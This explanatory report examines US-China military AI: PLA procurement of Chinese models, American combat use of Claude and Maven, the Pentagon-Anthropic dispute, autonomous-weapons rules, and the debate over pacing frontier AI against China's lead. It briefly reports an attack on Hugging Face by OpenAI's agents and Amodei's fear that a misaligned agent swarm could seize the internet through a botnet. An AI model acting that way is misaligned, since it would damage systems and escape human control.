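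In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (2025), Cheung and Lau found dozens of PLA procurement notices over six months for tools based on DeepSeek's models. They report that the procurement site carries about 25,000 notices a day, which would be roughly 4.5 million over the same period. Reuters, which saw the study before publication, found signs of DeepSeek in a dozen tenders but could not verify all the others.

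### The two House committees' evidence

The November 2026 House investigation adds newer notices that name several Chinese developers. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes five of them.

| Date | Models named | What the PLA wanted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Models on a military office network, adapted for local use |
| January 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" |
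| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | Comments on a project to develop software and AI agents on a network cut off from the internet |
| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Help with medical records and clinical decisions |
| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | Support for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" on a cyber range |

A cyber range is a closed network where people practise attacking and defending computers. The July notice is the most worrying because it links a particular model to offensive training. Like the others, it shows demand, but the committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA used DeepSeek.

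The notices also provide little evidence about the developers, since the PLA could run DeepSeek or Kimi on an isolated network without their help or knowledge. Publishing a model's weights makes this possible for every army, but it doesn't mean the developer works for any of them.

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP make a more serious claim about Zhipu because it concerns direct contact. In "Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force", an annex that covers the company separately from the notices, they found that people associated with the force's 1st Bureau had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The bureau's work is thought to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare.

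The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and Zhipu. American intelligence agencies use this phrase for a judgement that is plausible and credibly sourced but not corroborated enough for high confidence. IANS notes that the committees did not say what the visitors discussed. The visitors may have been buying software, asking for special versions of a model, or checking on a company whose products worried them. The committees also have a classified annex that may contain better evidence, but the public cannot judge it.

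A link between a developer and the military would not by itself set China apart from the United States, where several frontier developers have openly signed contracts with the Pentagon. Secrecy is a better reason for concern, because Zhipu's foreign customers cannot find out what it may have agreed to do, while Anthropic's customers could read about its dispute with the Pentagon in the newspapers.

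### From demand to use

Some Chinese military use is better established. A senior engineer at the institute that designed the J-15 and J-35 fighters said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek in aeronautical research. Cheung and Lau also mention trials of DeepSeek elsewhere in the armed forces. Chinese police use DeepSeek mostly for drafting documents and other basic tasks.

China's use of AI has probably gone furthest beyond trials in influence operations. Probasco and colleagues refer to reports that Beijing uses generative AI in its campaigns to sway Taiwanese opinion. Gertz, in *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns(Ⅰ)*, quotes the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body created by Congress, on AI-enhanced campaigns aimed at the American public. The clearest public case in cyber operations is the 2025 espionage campaign, in which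 the attackers used an American model. Anthropic blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state but did not show that the group belonged to the PLA.

The Washington Times (2026) reports that Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, said in April that the PLA already uses AI to increase its combat power. Paparo sees secret intelligence, so his view deserves some weight. But in the quoted remarks he talks about what "I think they see" in AI for targeting and data analysis, which describes the PLA's opinion of the technology more than any system in service.

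Parades are even weaker evidence. China has displayed autonomous drones, AI-equipped naval weapons and robot dogs, but experts told Euronews in *‘AI is the key to global power status’* (2026) that the extent of its military AI remains unclear.

PLA researchers disagree about how useful DeepSeek would be in combat. One paper from the National University of Defence Technology claims that DeepSeek's design cuts the energy needed for training by about 40% compared with GPT-4-class models. Another study says the model is an eighth the size of GPT-4 and small enough for drones, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, so that comparison is a guess. Other researchers report unstable response times, results that are hard to reproduce on a disrupted network, and tests too small to support firm conclusions.

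According to Cheung and Lau, experts at a PLA artillery academy consider DeepSeek's R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles and prefer the "more compact" V3, although V3 sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. But DeepSeek built R1 from V3, and the full versions are the same size, with 671 billion parameters each. The experts may have tested a reduced version, or the summary of their views may have mixed up two models. If they really thought V3 was smaller, they didn't know a basic fact about software they want to use on weapons.

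### American technology in Chinese military research

Chinese military researchers also rely on American AI. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found that researchers had trained defence systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. This is distillation for a military purpose, and banning Chinese models from American offices would not stop it.

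Chinese military researchers have also adapted an American open-weight model, Meta's Llama, according to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group. Reuters reported in November 2024 that a team including members of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences had used an early version of Llama to build a tool for military intelligence. Meta's terms forbade military use, but the company had no way to stop someone who already had the weights. Within days of the report, Meta gave American defence agencies and their contractors permission to use Llama.

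The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) covers AI among many other subjects. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), the commission found that the PLA was seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips because those made by Huawei and Cambricon are still inferior. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea reports that a Reuters investigation identified Chinese computing projects worth over $3 billion that use restricted Nvidia chips, though it doesn't say how many of them are military. Beijing may be refusing Nvidia's H200 to protect Huawei, but military engineers probably want whichever chips work now.

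The commission's job is to examine what trade with China means for American security, so it concentrates on dangers from China. Its evidence may still be right, but a reader who relied on it alone would have nothing to compare it with.

### Drones and political officers

China's greatest military advantage in AI may be its factories. In another column, Gertz summarises a report on the PLA's plans to use the commercial drone industry in wartime. Civilian drones, electric aircraft and self-driving vehicles would need only minor changes before the army could use them in battle. The PLA would put manufacturers' technicians in combat units and form civilian volunteer teams for reconnaissance and analysis. The report also says that China's adversaries are likely to use drones to kill generals and scientists.

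Large numbers of drones are less useful if the army adapts them slowly. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, found that lessons about drones take a year or more to reach the PLA's equipment. In Ukraine, both sides have changed their drones and jamming equipment within weeks. An army that took a year to adapt would start a war with outdated designs, although China's factories might let it catch up quickly once the fighting began.

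Party control may slow the Chinese army further. Joshua Arostegui, who studies the PLA at the US Army War College, told Gertz that compulsory political oversight and ethical reviews could hold Chinese units back. American and allied forces willing to give front-line systems more freedom might then have a decisive advantage in speed.

If Arostegui is right, the PLA is more restrained than its opponents in at least one respect, because Chinese units would have to consult more people before a machine could act. Many people who worry about autonomous weapons want this kind of human review. But the reviews may not protect civilians. Political officers exist to keep the army loyal to the Party, and a Party that distrusted its officers might prefer a machine that never disobeys. The Party could also drop the reviews if it were losing a war.

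### What American forces use

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's Claude was already available on classified networks through the software company Palantir. In December the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial models for everyday work, starting with Google's Gemini. It soon announced that it would add xAI's Grok, promising that live information from the social network X would give users a "decisive information advantage" (DefenseScoop, 2025). Much of this is office work, like the PLA's plan for medical records.

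American forces were using AI to help identify targets in combat before they had a frontier language model to assist them. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to help officers find and choose targets. In February 2024 an official at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg that image-recognition software had helped to identify targets for more than 85 air strikes that month.

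The Wall Street Journal reported that American forces used Claude, through Palantir, in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but it could not establish what Claude did. More is known about Claude's use in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February. According to The Washington Post, Maven and Claude together suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

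Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed in March that his forces were using several AI tools. He said that the tools did in seconds what had taken hours or days, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, though officers could have had longer to consider each one, because many work at the same time and had probably chosen some targets long before. Still, a final human decision may be a weak safeguard if nobody has time to check the information behind it.

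A strike on the first day hit a girls' school in Minab and killed at least 175 people, according to Iranian officials. The New York Times reported that a preliminary American inquiry blamed old data, because the building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base. The inquiry did not attribute the mistake to AI. But an AI system that ranks targets from the same database would repeat such an error faster, and an officer approving its suggestions would rely on the same false record.

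There is no comparable account of Chinese AI in combat. This is weak evidence of Chinese restraint, because China's army is not at war and so has no occasion to use its targeting software.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". The Pentagon said it had no plans for either use, but would not let a supplier decide what the armed forces could do within the law.

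Dario Amodei refused to give up the two limits. He accepted most military work, including partly autonomous weapons. He did not permanently rule out fully autonomous ones, but objected that present models were too unreliable for them. On 27 February, about an hour before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic to give way, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products and gave the Pentagon six months to replace them. After the deadline passed, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally uses for firms linked to foreign adversaries. American forces were still using Claude when the war with Iran began the next day.

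OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, and Sam Altman said it contained similar principles. But the published wording bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so the limit would change if the government changed its policy.

Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked Trump's order and one version of the supply-chain label, and found that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second version, based on a different law. The two decisions kept Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts but allowed other agencies to use Claude. Neither interim ruling settled whether the Pentagon had acted lawfully.

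The dispute supports both sides of the online debate. An American company publicly refused its own armed forces, and a judge sided with it against the president. This is hard to imagine in China, where a 2017 law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. But the US government tried to ruin the company for refusing, and a competitor took over the work the same day. A developer that objects can delay a use the Pentagon wants, but it probably cannot prevent it while other developers are willing.

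### Rules on autonomous weapons

American law does not ban autonomous weapons. The main rule is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, whose 2023 version defines them as weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The defence secretary can rewrite the directive without Congress's approval.

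China announced in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. It then defined these weapons so narrowly that the ban would cover almost nothing. A weapon meets the definition only if, among other things, it cannot be switched off, kills indiscriminately and can learn beyond what its makers expected. The ban would therefore allow a drone that picks its own targets but can be switched off.

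The American rule is more useful because it applies to weapons the Pentagon is likely to buy, and outsiders can read it and complain when officials ignore it. China has not published equivalent procedures, so outsiders cannot tell what the ethical reviews Arostegui mentions require. Both governments have avoided international commitments. At a conference on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration on responsible use, but China and the United States did not.

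### Capability, intention and restraint

A country is a military threat when it has the ability to do harm, a reason to do it and too few restraints. AI directly increases only the ability. The United States has shown that it can use frontier models in war, and it attacked two countries in the first two months of 2026. Someone in Tehran could reasonably consider American military AI a greater threat than Chinese military AI, whether or not the war was justified.

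For someone in Taipei, China's intentions matter more than its lack of recent combat experience. The commission found that the PLA was still making steady progress towards being ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, and that its exercises around the island had grown. American intelligence agencies said in March 2026, however, that China's leaders did not currently plan to invade in 2027 and had no fixed timetable. But the commission also concluded, as Gertz reports, that Xi's purges of the armed forces had left decisions about war more concentrated in one person than at any time since Mao, so fewer people can now tell him that an AI system's advice is wrong.

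The PLA's AI may be dangerous even though American models are ahead. Probasco and colleagues point out that the country with the best AI companies will not necessarily have the armed forces that use AI best. Finding ships in satellite images does not require a frontier model, and every few months a less advanced model is enough for cyberattacks. In its foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding from September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer competes with Zhipu, but the five-month gap is consistent with the British cyber tests.

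The committee also describes a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The incident is good evidence that people can do serious damage with Chinese open weights, but it is evidence about the PLA only if investigators find that the PLA was responsible.

None of these records shows either country letting AI decide whether to start a war or launch nuclear weapons. An existential threat from military AI would most likely involve one of those decisions, and the two governments have at least discussed them with each other.

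### Human control

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put this in their written accounts of the meeting. The commitment was easy to make, because neither government was known to want a machine in charge of its missiles, and it came with no inspections or penalties. It also covers only the final decision, so a president could still order a launch after having only a few minutes to decide and being misled by an AI system's false warning of incoming missiles.

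The understanding that Scott Bessent described in a television interview after the Shenzhen summit in November 2026 is much broader, since it would require human involvement in all military decisions made with AI. It is also much weaker, because no written statement from the talks contains it and neither side has explained what "involvement" means. It could mean that an officer examines the evidence for each target, or that someone approves a list of several hundred.

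Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that he supported the idea, but that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He expects AI mistakes to keep killing people until a catastrophe forces governments to reconsider. He also thinks too few people have worked out in detail how such a mistake might start a war or worsen one. Chinese and American officers could do some of that work together without revealing secrets, for example by agreeing what each side would do if an unmanned ship opened fire and its owner said nobody had ordered it to.

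## Does a lead over China buy time for safety?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants American companies to slow down and the United States to stay as far ahead of China as it can. He thinks a large lead makes slowing down possible. Donald Trump, by contrast, treats the lead as a reason not to slow down. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, quotes him as saying in September 2026, "Whoever wins AI wins."

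### Amodei's argument

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, because developers now use it to build its successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei fears that in six to twelve months, a swarm of agents that is more capable but no better aligned could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

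His argument about China has four steps:

1. An extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on safety.
2. A Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. Projects linked to the CCP would take risks that American companies avoid, and even if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.
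3. If democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed down will overtake them.
4. Democracies should therefore make their lead as large as possible.

Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much from models too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Current models do both. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he wants developers to use the extra time to run their systems more carefully, improve alignment, study what happens inside models and test them better. He would first give outside evaluators much the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on limits, which might require antitrust exemptions, and governments would try to reach an agreement with China.

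The argument developed from an earlier one in Amodei's October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", which proposed an "entente" of democracies. The coalition would secure the AI supply chain, build AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer the technology's benefits to countries that supported it. Eventually its rivals would do better to accept the offer than to compete. Democracies would move fast to gain a lead, which would give them bargaining power. By 2026, Amodei wanted them to use up part of that lead by going slower.

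He had already told ChinaTalk in an early 2025 interview that a country two years ahead could perhaps spend six months of its lead on making its systems safe. He called the objection that China would jump ahead if America slowed down "absolutely correct", and admitted that his own plan might be futile.

### What safety rules would cost

Some opponents of AI regulation apply the third step to any safety rule, however small. Scott Alexander replies to them in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* by estimating the cost of laws such as California's and New York's. He bases the estimate on one requirement, that large developers test whether their models could help cause mass casualties.

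Alexander puts the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, which already do such tests, at about $5 million and $15 million. He assumes a large company would have to spend $25 million. Training GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most 0.1% to the cost. People who work at AI companies told him that most of the burden would be complexity, staff and delay, and suggested 1% instead. Outside audits and chips that report their location might add another 1%. A 10-to-1 American advantage in compute would then shrink to about 9.8 to 1.

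One per cent of a twelve-month development cycle is 3.65 days, compared with a lead of several months. Calculating from compute gives a similar result. Alexander equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of compute adds the same amount of time to the lead, a fall in the advantage from 10 times to 9.8 times shortens the lead by three to six days.

Alexander also considers what would happen if he were wrong by a factor of ten and there were ten such rules. Training would then cost twice as much and the advantage would fall to 5 to 1, a loss of roughly four to seven months by the same conversion. He agrees that this could decide a close race. But he points out that unrestricted chip sales to China could reduce the advantage to less than 2 to 1, and that some of the loudest critics of safety rules support those sales.

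He thinks safety rules might even lengthen the lead. Better security would both contain dangerous AI and keep out Chinese spies, and chips that report their location are harder to smuggle. A modest law might also prevent a small disaster that would provoke a much harsher law.

The 1% estimate leaves out the cost of a bad result. Testing is cheap when the model passes, but the rules cost the most when they uncover a serious problem, because the company may have to retrain the model or abandon it, as OpenAI did when it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The estimate also excludes deliberate slowing, which Amodei proposes. If a law makes developers wait six months, they lose that time even if the tests are free.

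### Krishnan's reply

The blogger Rohit Krishnan agrees with most of Alexander's points but rejects his conclusion. In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he argues that safety work slows down everyone else in the organisation. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, work in its legal department, and he thinks they strain the business by much more than 2.5%. He doesn't measure the strain, and he concedes that Facebook must consider it worthwhile. But if new procedures made an AI company even 5% slower, it would lose about eighteen days a year, five times as much as Alexander's figure implies.

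Krishnan thinks the answer depends on five things: how quickly AI takes off, how hard alignment is, how many companies have the best models, how much rules slow them down, and how long China needs to catch up. Each has four possible levels, which gives 1,024 combinations. He had Claude assign each combination a probability but does not claim the probabilities are accurate. His decision tree is more informative than they are.

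| How AI develops | What decides the contest | Effect of safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid self-improvement, close race | Every month | Disastrous if they slow developers much, harmless if they don't |
| Rapid self-improvement, durable US lead | Quality of models | There is time for safety work, and six months' delay might be fine |
| Gradual progress | Quality of models | Almost free while the compute advantage lasts |
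| Gradual progress | Use of AI across the economy | Harmful if they slow down businesses that adopt AI |

Krishnan concludes that Alexander is right only in a few of these situations. But if the rules really cause a four-day delay, they do no serious harm in any row of the table. Alexander concedes the danger in the last row. He criticises Colorado's 2024 AI law for burdening schools, hospitals and small businesses, and says that the safety laws he defends barely affect such organisations. The two writers therefore disagree mainly about how much the rules slow work inside AI companies, which nobody has measured well.

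Krishnan also wonders whether the brilliant young people AI companies want to hire would put up with more compliance work. A commenter with many friends in AI research replied that most of them want to build AGI with some care, and that this is why many have joined Anthropic. The commenter admitted to selection bias.

### How large a lead is enough

Deliberately slowing down would use up far more of the lead, so the size of the lead matters. Qian could not get anyone in Washington to give a figure for how large it should be, but infers from current policy that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". Amodei also calls for the largest possible lead in his essay. One way to enlarge it is to develop American AI faster, including through recursive self-improvement, the process Amodei wants to slow.

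Qian argues that no measured lead would satisfy people who fear losing to China, because their fear does not come from the measurements. When tests show Chinese models months behind, they point instead to China's engineers, power stations, data and factories, or to the popularity of its open-weight models. She calls these worries the "but China" bundle. Most of them have little effect on who has the best model, but together they always give people a reason to get further ahead before slowing down. She expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

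Her account of the psychology rests largely on conversations during one trip, and some of the worries, such as the one about factories, are reasonable. But she is right that people who argue for slowing down later need to specify when.

Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety work, but his own numbers suggest that using up the entire American lead over China would provide one year at best. In a second essay, published on 30 November 2026 and quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he wrote that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. At worst, the United States would have six months when it needed twenty-four. An agreement with China could supply the rest, but the plan would then depend on that agreement rather than the lead.

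Others think Amodei's year or two is much too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) gives the view of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, where he works. The group believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. It therefore favors pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate. The United States would resume only if the talks failed and the CCP seemed determined to race, and it would then go as slowly as it could without losing.

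A larger lead might also be dangerous in itself. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but argues that an overwhelming American lead could make Chinese leaders think they have little time left to act. He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American projects before the advantage became durable. This is speculation, and those leaders may not believe in AGI at all. The danger is greatest when the lead is large and still growing, which is what Amodei's fourth step tries to achieve.

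Stefan Bauschard also argues that military advantage depends on whether one side can do something the other cannot detect, counter or recover from. On this view, Amodei's third step is too simple, because a Chinese company could release the best general model without China gaining the power to dominate anyone.

### American progress pulls China along

The third step also assumes that Chinese developers would keep up their pace if American ones slowed down. According to a counterargument on LessWrong, Chinese developers distil American models, so each American advance helps China advance too, and an American slowdown would slow both countries.

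ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates this effect and calls it "drafting", after the way cyclists ride close behind a leader to meet less wind. Besides distilling models, a follower can use methods that others have already proved, buy older training data cheaply, and benefit from leaks and gossip. The article cites a finding by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. That should give them a lead of about thirteen months, but the observed lead is six or seven. The institute attributes the difference of six and a half months to distillation.

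On a rough calculation from these figures, Chinese developers could match American models, mostly by copying, six or seven months after American developers stopped improving them altogether. To clearly surpass those models, Chinese developers would have to rely on their own compute, which puts them about thirteen months behind. A pause could therefore last up to twice as long as the visible lead before China pulled ahead. That is the optimistic end of the range, because a company that has copied a strong model can use it to do research and may pull ahead sooner.

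A partial slowdown would use up less of the lead. The sixteen-fold difference in compute is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. If American companies gave up half their compute, the thirteen-month advantage would shrink to just under ten months. If drafting still gave China six and a half months, the visible lead would fall from about six and a half months to about three. ChinaTalk likewise concludes that limits on compute would use up a chunk of the lead, but probably not all of it.

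The article expresses even more confidence in another policy, in which developers keep building but wait longer to release each model. If American companies waited an extra six months, the material Chinese developers learn from would be six months older, and the true gap might not change. But the article acknowledges that this isn't really pacing, because the unreleased models would keep improving. They could still cause incidents during testing. The policy protects the lead well because it does so little to slow American development.

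All of this depends on how much China gains from American work, and there is little evidence about that. The institute based its figure partly on DeepSeek's published experiments in distilling its own R1 model. If Chinese developers have learned more on their own than the institute assumes, they would slow down less without an American leader to follow. If American defences against distillation work, the visible lead should grow, but a later American slowdown would slow China less because China would no longer be relying on American models.

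In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Avi Parrack, a researcher at Forethought, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He thinks the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, rather than being a few months ahead in research. As AI does more of the research, more compute means more AI researchers and more experiments, so the side with more compute can recover lost time. He considers the objection that this advantage could shrink just when it was most needed, because China might pool its compute while the United States could not. If four American companies shared nine units of compute equally, each would have only 2.25 times as much as a single Chinese project with one unit.

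### Would anyone spend the lead on safety?

A lead only creates an opportunity to be careful. OscarD noted in a footnote to his EA Forum essay that a year's lead offers more opportunity than a month's, but he was unsure that the United States would use it.

By December 2026 there was some evidence. Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and longest stage of building its next model, from November to January. Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial". That is 12% to 23% of a lead of six to twelve months, close to the quarter he suggested in 2025. But the company's other research continued. In Lifland's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

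Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier to help develop later ones. Lifland expects this rule to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company keeps to it throughout a period of rapid self-improvement. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer, with exceptions for safety work. Lifland expects that to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that the proposed law would use a substantial part of the American lead and that the voluntary steps use very little.

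In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait absurd. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50. He now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison, and that the driver should stop. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI, in which case the 14-day waits would total twelve weeks.

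A company can do more safety work without delaying development, so delay is only one measure of its effort. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, will add more than a hundred others, and has fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. However, Amodei describes these steps as experiments, so Anthropic could drop them.

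Competition among American companies limits their ability to slow down for safety more than competition from China does. Amodei says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waits six months will be overtaken by another American company before a Chinese one catches up. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and one of its managers had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. The American industry as a whole holds the lead over China, and no single company can decide to use that lead to slow down.

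That is Amodei's reason for wanting a law. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the largest companies to write the rules for their own benefit. Both dangers are real, but leaving the decision to companies racing each other is unlikely to produce the extra year or two Amodei wants.

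### Is there a finish line?

Whether losing the lead would matter depends on what happens to the country that comes second. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander argues that the countries that invented electricity, cars and computers did not rule the world as a result, and that other countries soon had the technology too. If AI is like this, the loser would end up in a position that Krishnan compares to Europe's and doesn't consider so bad.

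The exception is rapid self-improvement, which Alexander doubts present methods will produce. To take invented numbers, if AI doubles in ability every four months, a developer six months ahead has a system 2.8 times as able as its rival's. If AI doubles every two weeks, the same lead amounts to thirteen doublings, making its system about 8,000 times as able, and the lagging country may no longer be able to defend itself.

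A commenter on Krishnan's post argued that even then, being first need not mean winning, because a follower only a few months behind will eventually overtake the leader if its AI improves itself faster. Suppose the leader's system doubles every fourteen days and the follower's, which starts six months later, doubles every ten. The follower catches up about fifteen months after it starts. No real process could double that often for so long, and fifteen months would give the leader plenty of time to buy up the world's chips or sabotage its rival. The commenter recognised this as the main uncertainty and did not expect any AI company to use such dirty tactics, but a government might.

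The case for guarding every month of the lead is therefore strongest if AI systems improve themselves rapidly. But researchers would then have the least time to study each new system before it built the next, and a government that had saved its lead for this moment would need a pause just when pausing risked the most. If progress is gradual, democracies can slow down, because falling behind China temporarily would not mean permanent defeat.

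### Tegmark's objection

Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 pause letter, answered the entente proposal in an October 2024 LessWrong post. He argued that people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He called the competition a suicide race because both sides would lose as soon as either built an AGI that couldn't be controlled, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser.

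Tegmark wants both countries to build AI tools that people can control and leave AGI alone until somebody knows how to make it safe. He thinks each government would impose safety standards on its own companies, since neither wants its companies to create something that could overthrow it. His plan relies on leaders recognising the danger in time. It would also be hard to distinguish a powerful tool from an AGI, because developers already use the same models for office work and AI research.

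Bauschard makes the related criticism that Amodei fears losing control of AI until he discusses China, and then assumes that AI will obey. This is unfair to Amodei, because the passage Bauschard quotes first warns that Chinese projects would run alignment risks, then says that China could dominate others if it avoided them. The criticism is stronger against the claim that an American lead is safe. If American companies cannot control their systems either, being first gives them no advantage. Amodei's argument depends on these companies learning to control them in the time the lead provides.

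Amodei rejects a complete halt partly because he thinks it is possible to build AI safely, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. To stop in time, Anthropic would have to reach that conclusion before its own system became too capable to correct, and while competitors in California and China were only a few months behind.

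## What treating AI as a US-China contest has done in policy

Amodei and Trump disagree about slowing down AI development, but both consider an American lead over China essential. Many officials go further and adopt the rivalry frame, which treats AI policy as a choice between an American and a Chinese victory. Whether this is a sound basis for policy depends on how well it describes the United States and China, what it has led governments to do, and whether the two countries can still reach the agreements they both need.

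### The Manhattan Project proposal

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body created by Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This was the top recommendation in the commission's annual report. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI".

Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, replied the same day in a newsletter that he also posted on the EA Forum. The report had 793 pages and 344 endnotes, but he found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the sections that recommended racing to build it. None came with evidence that China was also racing to build AGI. He also found basic mistakes, including several references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and a definition of AGI as both equal to humans and better than the best humans.

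Lovely then looked at the Chinese government's 2017 plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an industry worth about $190 billion in 2024 money. Because market forecasters expected the global industry to reach $827 billion by then, he read the plan as an ambition for ordinary industrial growth. But an industry's size is weak evidence of whether anyone is trying to build AGI, and the plan predates modern language models. One reader called the plan irrelevant to what Chinese leaders privately think now. The reader also thought the technical mistakes didn't matter, because people who get product names wrong can still be right about how much AGI would matter.

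Lovely answered that the commission's failure to find evidence of a race was fairly convincing evidence against one. That would be true if the commission had looked hard, but the few mentions of AGI suggest that it didn't, so the lack of evidence discredits the recommendation but is only weak evidence about whether China is racing.

The same reader agreed with Lovely's larger point. The reader thought China had probably not been racing towards AGI but might be deciding whether to start, based partly on what the United States seemed to intend. If so, an official American call to race could help prompt China to start racing.

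The comparison with the Manhattan Project soon reappeared in the White House. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme that uses AI for scientific research. His order described a race for global technological dominance and compared the programme's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project.

### What Beijing and Chinese companies want from AI

The Chinese government issued its main plan for AI, AI Plus, in August 2025, and its targets are for adoption. According to Meta-Guide's *China's Accelerated Rise in AI Power and Global Competition*, the government wants more than 70% uptake of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in the plan. The five-year plan published in March 2026 mentions only exploring ways to develop general AI, and the Chinese term for AGI is closer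 to "general-purpose AI". The government has also not tried to centralize the country's compute, which a serious state project to build AGI would require.

Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes Chinese policymakers and most of the industry as more interested in efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical machines. It attributes this partly to a shortage of compute and capital. That makes China's priorities less reassuring, because a government that avoids an AGI race for lack of chips might join one when it has more.

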